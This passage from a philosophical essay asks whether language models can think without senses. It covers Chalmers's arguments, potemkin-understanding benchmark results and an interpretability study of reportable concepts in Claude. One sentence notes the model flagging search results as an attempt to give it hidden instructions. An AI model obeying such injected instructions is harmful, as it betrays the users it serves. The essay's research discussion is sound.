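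Chalmers is tentatively inclined towards a different answer, that even a text-only model can have sensory representations, experiences or concepts, at least when it processes images encoded as text. If it handles them well enough, he says, this might count as a kind of sensing, and the boundary between sensing and thinking blurs. This answer treats models alike if they process the same information in nearly the same way. It doesn't imply that a model gets a sensory concept of red by reading novels.

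Mary is a problem for this answer. In her room, she could read the colour values of every pixel in a photograph of a tomato and work out what it showed, but she still wouldn't know what red looks like. Chalmers can reply that people process images and language in completely different ways, so reading the numbers doesn't make Mary's brain do what it does when she sees. A language model might process both in the same way. But this reply assumes a model for which translation is trivial, and most photographs, written out as text, were too long for the input of Wu and colleagues' models.

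The answer also helps the grounding theorist. If reading image files is a kind of sensing, a text-only model that reads them is not a thinker without senses. She could say that the model understands red because it has, in effect, begun to see. The arithmetical pure thinker is still a possible counterexample to her general thesis, since it receives no input.

The remaining answer is that only multimodal models have sensory representations, experiences or concepts, because images and text have different functional roles in those models. The human nervous system offers some support for this. Signals from the eyes and ears travel as similar electrical pulses but lead to very different experiences, presumably because the brain processes them differently. So a common format doesn't prove that two inputs have the same role.

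Whether the roles differ depends on the model's design. Tong and colleagues built separate components for text and images, and found that this improved the model's performance with both. Their model also predicts text one token at a time but generates an image by gradually removing noise from the whole of it. Wu and colleagues convert patches of an image into vectors and send them through the same network as text. Chalmers's puzzle is much harder to avoid with this second design than with the first. Someone who appeals to functional roles may have to say that, of two models with similar abilities, one has sensory concepts and the other lacks them because their engineers arranged the components differently.

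She would also have to agree with Chalmers about a text-only model that acquired the right roles through training. If it were trained on enough images written out as text, it might develop parts of the network that keep track of which pixels are neighbours and respond to edges and colours, as a vision model's do. Its images would then have a visual role even though they arrived as text.

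## A trained language model as a candidate thinker

Chalmers's puzzle about image files concerns which concepts a model would have if it had any. It leaves open whether any trained network has concepts at all. If pure thinkers are possible, then lacking senses doesn't rule out that a network thinks, but the network may still fail to think for other reasons.

A defender of language models therefore needs a positive reason to believe that a network thinks. In the slides for his 2023 address, Chalmers treats passing the Turing test as evidence of thought that stands unless something defeats it. He lists possible defeaters for the models of the time: they made bad mistakes in reasoning, had no genuine memory, never started a train of thought on their own and had no stable goals. None of these has much to do with the senses. He allows that these defeaters may be good reasons to deny that those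 models thought, or that the models may have been borderline thinkers, as fish might be.

### Predicting text as well as possible

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning roughly that the models string words together by probability, without regard to meaning. Chalmers replies that this confuses the way a network learns with what it does afterwards. Training rewards only correct predictions of text, but the best way to predict text may be to work out what the text is about. His positive argument goes as follows:

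1. Plausibly, an algorithm that truly minimised error in predicting text, subject to constraints, would need deep models of the world and genuine thought.
2. If so, optimising a language model's predictions far enough should lead to world models and thought.

Suppose a bookkeeper's letter lists twelve payments that nobody has listed together before, then gives their total. A predictor that relies only on which numbers often appear in letters will almost always get the total wrong, while one that adds up the payments will get it right. Similarly, knowledge of how bridges carry weight helps predict how an engineer's report on a collapsed bridge continues. The argument assumes only training on text, so if it succeeds, such training could produce something like Chalmers's thinker/talker.

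The phrase "subject to constraints" matters because a predictor with unlimited storage could look up any passage in a table of best continuations, without working anything out. Ned Block described a machine of this kind in 1981, and most people agree that it wouldn't think. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces of text, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible passages just twenty pieces long, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a network of realistic size can't store such a table and has to use shorter methods.

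Some evidence supports the part of the argument about world models. *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2023) studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that learned without labelled examples. These networks formed what the paper calls an abstract world model. When the experimenters added a bottleneck that made the network express its internal computations in words, the words came to correspond almost one-to-one to features of the plan used to build the inputs.

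### Three ways out of the argument

Chalmers lists three ways to resist his argument. A critic can say that no neural network algorithm supports thought, that algorithms without thought predict text at least as well as algorithms with it, or that optimisation can't find the best algorithms.

The brain is itself a network of neurons, so anyone who takes the first way out has to say what an artificial network lacks. They might name life or consciousness, or cite Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that language models can't have the intentions that meaning requires. These objections may be right, but they don't depend on a lack of senses, and most of them would apply equally to a model with a camera.

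The second is harder to answer, because having a model of something isn't the same as thinking about it. A weather simulation contains a detailed model of the atmosphere, but few people would say it thinks about rain. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching enormous numbers of positions, and many people would hesitate to call that thinking too. Perhaps the best predictor of text would be a huge collection of such routines.

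A defender can point out that text, unlike chess, covers everything people think about. To predict the next step of an original argument, an algorithm may have to follow the argument. A critic can answer that simulating an argument isn't thinking, just as simulating a storm doesn't produce rain. But simulating addition does produce a real sum. If thinking is like addition, a good enough simulation of a writer's reasoning would itself be reasoning. This will probably persuade someone who accepts that thoughts get their content from their role in reasoning, but it won't persuade Harnad, who holds that thoughts must be connected to the things they are about.

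As for the third, training adjusts a network's numbers in small steps and can settle on shortcuts that work well enough. Suppose only one word in ten thousand depends on a difficult calculation. A network that always gets this word wrong will still predict nearly as well on average as one that always gets it right, so training does little to push the network toward learning the calculation. The remaining errors matter more with more training and a larger network, but training still isn't guaranteed to find the best algorithm. Chalmers concludes only that thinking language models are possible and that "we just have to find them". Determining whether anyone has found one requires evidence about trained networks.

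### Models that can define a concept but not use it

On Chalmers's two-tiered theory of content, a model with the concept *haiku* would be disposed to infer that a poem has three lines if it is a haiku, and to deny that a five-line poem is one. These dispositions would have to be fairly stable. If the model accepted the five-line poem as a haiku in one conversation and rejected it in the next for no reason, there might be no fact about which concept it had.

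Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested something close to this. They first explain why a short exam can show that a student understands a concept. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out every misunderstanding a person is likely to have. They call such a set of questions a keystone. In their formal definition, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks each relevant string of text as valid or invalid, and *f\** is the correct interpretation. A set of strings *S* is a keystone if any human interpretation that agrees with *f\** on every string in *S* agrees with it everywhere, and no string can be removed from *S* without losing this property.

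Questions that test whether a person understands a concept may not rule out misunderstandings that only a machine would have. If a model answers these questions correctly but applies the concept wrongly elsewhere, Mancoridis and colleagues say it has "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explains that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. When asked to fill in the missing word of such a poem, it chooses one that doesn't rhyme, then correctly says that the word doesn't rhyme.

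"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, and treated a correct definition as an initial sign of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, produce examples that met certain conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. For game theory, economics PhD students wrote the examples to classify. For psychological biases, behavioural scientists labelled posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

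The table shows how often a model failed after defining the concept correctly. Classification scores are scaled so that guessing, which would be wrong half the time, scores 1. A score of 0.50 therefore means that a quarter of the answers were wrong. The numbers for producing and editing examples are the share of failures, without scaling. The last column comes from another test, in which a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, had to say which it was. Those scores are also scaled so that guessing scores 1.

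| Model | Input | Classifying | Producing | Editing | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5 | text and images | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | text and images | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Gemini-2.0 | text and images | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2-VL | text and images | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.3 | text | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | text | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
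| DeepSeek-R1 | text | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 |

Overall, the models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples and failed the other two tasks 40% of the time. A lack of senses doesn't seem to explain this. Never having heard anything might explain the failures with rhyme, but the models also failed with concepts from game theory, which have no particular sound or look. Models that take images also didn't do clearly better than models that take only text, although this is weak evidence because the models differ in many other ways.

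For an inferentialist, the last column matters most. Someone who always misapplies a word in the same way may have a definite concept that differs from other people's. DeepSeek-R1 failed often but rarely contradicted itself, so it may have had slightly unusual concepts. GPT-4o contradicted its earlier answer in about a third of cases, which makes it harder to say that it had any definite concept. Claude-3.5 was the best at producing examples but almost as inconsistent as GPT-4o.

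A second, automated test gave worse results. Each model wrote new questions related to an exam question it had answered correctly, then answered them and graded its answers. It also wrote slightly wrong answers and graded those. The average score was 0.62, with 1 again representing guessing, so the models gave the unexpected grade about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own mistakes. But a mistake doesn't always show a misunderstanding. A person who knows what a second cousin is can lose track of the generations in a complicated family, and a model might do the same.

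It is also unclear how well people would do on the same tests, since many students can recite a definition of Pareto optimality but fail to recognise a case of it. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they give no human scores for comparison. They did find that a stricter keystone, which also required correct classifications, predicted later success only slightly better. All the models they tested date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may be more consistent.

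### What a model has in mind

A newer Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), looked inside models for concepts that they can report and reason with. Its central idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain does most of its work in separate processes outside awareness. A few items at a time enter a shared workspace, where many processes can use them and the person can report them. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed the version of the theory that inspired much of the work, according to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

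A language model updates its vectors in a series of layers. The researchers calculated how a small change to the vector at one layer would affect the vectors at the last layer, from which the model predicts words:

J = average of (change in the final vectors ÷ change in the vector at this layer)

They averaged over a thousand passages to find effects that hold in general. With this matrix, which they call the Jacobian lens, they could list the words that any internal state tends to make the model output, now or later. The lens also gave them a vector for each word, so they could replace one concept with another. The experiment described earlier that transferred word vectors between two models used the same kind of vector.

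In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they swapped the vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

They then split the model's representation of a concept into the part made up of word vectors and the rest. The word-vector part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it alone worked in 59% of trials, while swapping everything else worked in 5%. The concepts a model can report therefore seem to depend on a small part of its internal activity. They also state that a model with this part suppressed could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning.

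In another example, which resembles the arithmetical thinker, the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. When the model was halfway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". The model wrote only the sentence. In repeated tests, the relevant word almost never appeared in the lens without such an instruction, so the model had not drifted onto the subject by chance.

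This is better evidence that the model uses a concept in reasoning than a correct definition would be. The model seems to have reached seven by way of nine, and the swapping experiments show that such states can affect its answers. Yet the lens identifies a state by the words it leads to, so a grounding theorist can say that the state labelled "nine" is connected only to the word "nine" and to other words. The experiment can show that the state has the right role in a calculation, but only someone who thinks that such a role is enough to give the state content will conclude that the model was thinking about a number.

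Another test may help to explain potemkins. The researchers gave the model a passage set in the past. When they asked for the next word, the model produced one that fitted the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When they asked when the events took place, "past" did appear. The model was sensitive to the tense both times, but only the second question brought up a concept it could report. If knowledge can guide a model's writing without being available for other purposes, a model might also define a rhyme scheme without using the definition when it writes a poem. This is speculation, since the experiment didn't test definitions.

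The researchers concede that the lens is imperfect. For example, it normally finds only concepts that correspond to a single piece of text. They were also studying their own company's models, though a post on Hugging Face, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example with an open model. The post adds that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

### The argument from rationality

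In *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think* (2024), Stoljar and Zhang start from the requirement that a thinker must respond to its evidence. Their argument has two premises:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

The conclusion follows because if ChatGPT thought, it would have to be both rational and not rational. As Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) explain in *How LLMs Might Think*, Stoljar and Zhang call a subject rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference correct if its premises entail or support its conclusion. Stoljar and Zhang defend the first premise, that ChatGPT is rational if it thinks, by considering someone whose beliefs never support one another. They think it would be better to say that this person isn't a thinker than to call them an extremely irrational one.

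The second premise depends on what evidence ChatGPT has. According to Stoljar and Zhang, this evidence is always about patterns of words. If the model inferred that Paris is the capital of France from the fact that "Paris" often follows "the capital of France is", it would confuse a word with a city. They allow that its conclusions might also be about words, in which case its inferences would be correct, but it would be reasoning only about text.

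This argument could be a problem for systems that learn everything from text, but it doesn't affect Chalmers's arithmetical thinker, which draws conclusions about numbers from premises about numbers. However, as Chalmers argued in reply to the octopus story, text can be evidence about the world. The inference about Paris is therefore sound as long as the model also has some idea of why people write what they do.

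If Stoljar and Zhang were right, giving a language model a camera wouldn't help much. A model that receives images has evidence about patterns of pixels, and one could likewise object that pixels aren't cities. A person's brain receives only nerve signals, yet nobody concludes that people have beliefs only about nerves. Whatever lets people form beliefs about cities from nerve signals might let a model form them from text, unless text lacks something the senses provide. Stoljar and Zhang would then have to say what text lacks, as grounding theorists try to do.

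### Minds that only associate

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise. They argue that anyone who is irrational in the relevant sense makes incorrect inferences, and that making an inference, even an incorrect one, is a way of thinking. A mathematics teacher who finds a faulty step in a student's proof doesn't conclude that the student made no inference. So if a language model were irrational, it would be a thinker.

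Gottlieb and colleagues consider several theories of inference and find that all of them allow for bad inferences. Their argument is convincing about single mistakes, but it doesn't quite show that a mind could make only bad inferences, and Stoljar and Zhang were describing someone who never gets anything right. A bad chess move is still a move, but someone who puts pieces on the board at random isn't playing chess badly. Similarly, perhaps nothing counts as an inference unless the one who makes it gets some inferences right.

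They also suggest that a system might make no inferences at all, and so be neither rational nor irrational. It might move from one thought to another only by association, as someone thinks of France on hearing the word "Paris". Associations don't respond to reasons. A person who once got sick after eating lutefisk (a Scandinavian fish dish) may feel ill at the smell of it, even after learning that poison on the fish caused the sickness. To weaken such an association, one has to present the smell many times without the sickness (extinction) or pair it with something pleasant (counterconditioning).

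Gottlieb and colleagues turn this into a test. If the only direct ways to change a transition between thoughts are extinction and counterconditioning, the transition is probably associative. They then consider the ways in which people change a language model:

| Method | What happens | How Gottlieb and colleagues classify it |
|---|---|---|
| More training on text | A model that always follows "sleep" with "furiously" reads many texts in which it doesn't, and stops. | extinction |
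| Training on people's ratings | A model that calls questions stupid gets low scores for it, and stops. | counterconditioning |
| Changing the settings for random choice | The model gives more varied answers. | not a direct change to any one transition |
| Conversation | The user gives the model information or a reason. | not a response to a reason |

Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that if language models think at all, they probably only associate. Conversation is the difficult case for this view, because models appear to respond to reasons all the time. For example, given that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this doesn't look much like association. They reply that to act for a reason, one must believe it, and that a model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on the adjustable numbers set in training. Conversation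 leaves these numbers unchanged, so they argue that it can't give the model a new belief.

This reply depends on an assumption about where a model's beliefs could be. Some people with severe amnesia can follow an argument for a minute and draw the right conclusion, although they form no lasting memory of it, and we wouldn't say that they merely associate. A model also has temporary states, which change with every word of a conversation. In Anthropic's experiments, the nine on the way to seven was a temporary state, and the researchers could change the model's answer by changing such states without altering anything set in training. Gottlieb and colleagues could deny that these states are beliefs, but they would have to give a reason.

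If they are right, Chalmers's account of content faces a problem when applied to language models. On that account, structural concepts get their content mainly through inference, and a mind that only associates makes no inferences. A text-only model of this kind would lack both the concepts that come from experience and those that come from reasoning. Its thoughts could still be about things if they inherited their reference from people's words, as externalists suggest. But it couldn't be much like the pure thinker who proves that there are infinitely many primes, because each step of that proof has to follow from what came before.

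### Starting from what people observe

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) think that philosophers have approached the question backwards. They begin with simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. They then argue that having one mental capacity requires having others, since ChatGPT must know what the words mean to understand the question, and must have beliefs to know anything. Continuing in this way, they conclude that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent.

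Cappelen and Dever reject two common reasons for doubting that language models have minds. The first is that a model is "just" autocomplete. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it doesn't follow that it is *only* linen and cotton and has no value. The second is that models make strange mistakes. Children also give irrelevant answers and take advice from imaginary friends, and nobody doubts that they have minds. Mancoridis and colleagues' results are therefore not enough to show that a model has no mind. Cappelen and Dever allow that a model might have an alien mind, with thoughts unlike any of ours. But if inferences determine content, inconsistent answers make it harder to say what those thoughts are about.

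Cappelen and Dever reverse the grounding objection. A critic argues that a model must be grounded to talk about the world, and that it isn't grounded, so it doesn't talk about the world. They reply that it plainly does talk about the world, so if grounding is necessary, it must be grounded. Similarly, they argue, we are surer that people can use "Paris" to talk about Paris than we are of any theory of how they do it. Like other externalists, they explain how a model could be grounded by appealing to the people who wrote its training text. They give billions of conversations with ChatGPT much more weight than a few theorists' reactions to the strange story of the octopus.

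Cappelen and Dever take a similar view of bodies. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, has argued that a system can't have beliefs about our shared world unless it can update them in light of evidence from that world. Cappelen and Dever told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that they had drawn a marble at random. ChatGPT was 99.9% confident that the marble was red. When they added that the marble was small, its confidence fell to zero. A critic may object that ChatGPT only received more text. Cappelen and Dever answer that being told something is a way of encountering a fact, and that people's contact with the world also goes through their senses. They add that most believers think their gods can reason without a body, and that nobody presents research on embodiment as a proof of atheism.

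Their case is only as strong as the observation it starts from. Billions of people's judgments would be strong evidence if they were independent, but they may all have the same cause. People are used to fluent sentences coming from someone who means them, so they would probably react much the same whether or not a model understood anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain these reactions as pretence. Cappelen and Dever devote a chapter to arguing that people who say ChatGPT understands them are neither pretending nor speaking loosely. Even if that is right, those people could sincerely believe that ChatGPT understands them and be mistaken.

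If Cappelen and Dever are right, a text-only ChatGPT was an actual thinker without eyes or ears, so someone arguing that language models think doesn't need to appeal to pure thinkers. However, their method could never identify a pure thinker, because a pure thinker has no outputs and nobody could observe it answering a question. To decide whether it thinks, we would have to rely on a theory or on judgments about imaginary cases, and Cappelen and Dever distrust both.

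### Models that take images and use tools

When Chalmers gave his address in January 2023, a critic could say that ChatGPT had only ever received text. That isn't true of today's leading models. In Anthropic's study, the lens showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognising a face in an image, and flagging suspicious search results as an attempt to give it hidden instructions.

A model with tools can search the web for information written after its training, or run a program, check whether it fails, and try again. The model then receives text that depends on what it did, which the octopus never got while it was only listening. Ma and Narayanan would count this as grounding even for a model without a camera.

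These changes weaken the original argument against current models, but they also make the models less useful as evidence that thought doesn't require senses. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the concept *nine*, it may have acquired it from text alone, or images of nine things may have helped. To find out, researchers would have to look for the same internal steps in a model that had received only text, and compare it with a similar model that had also received images.
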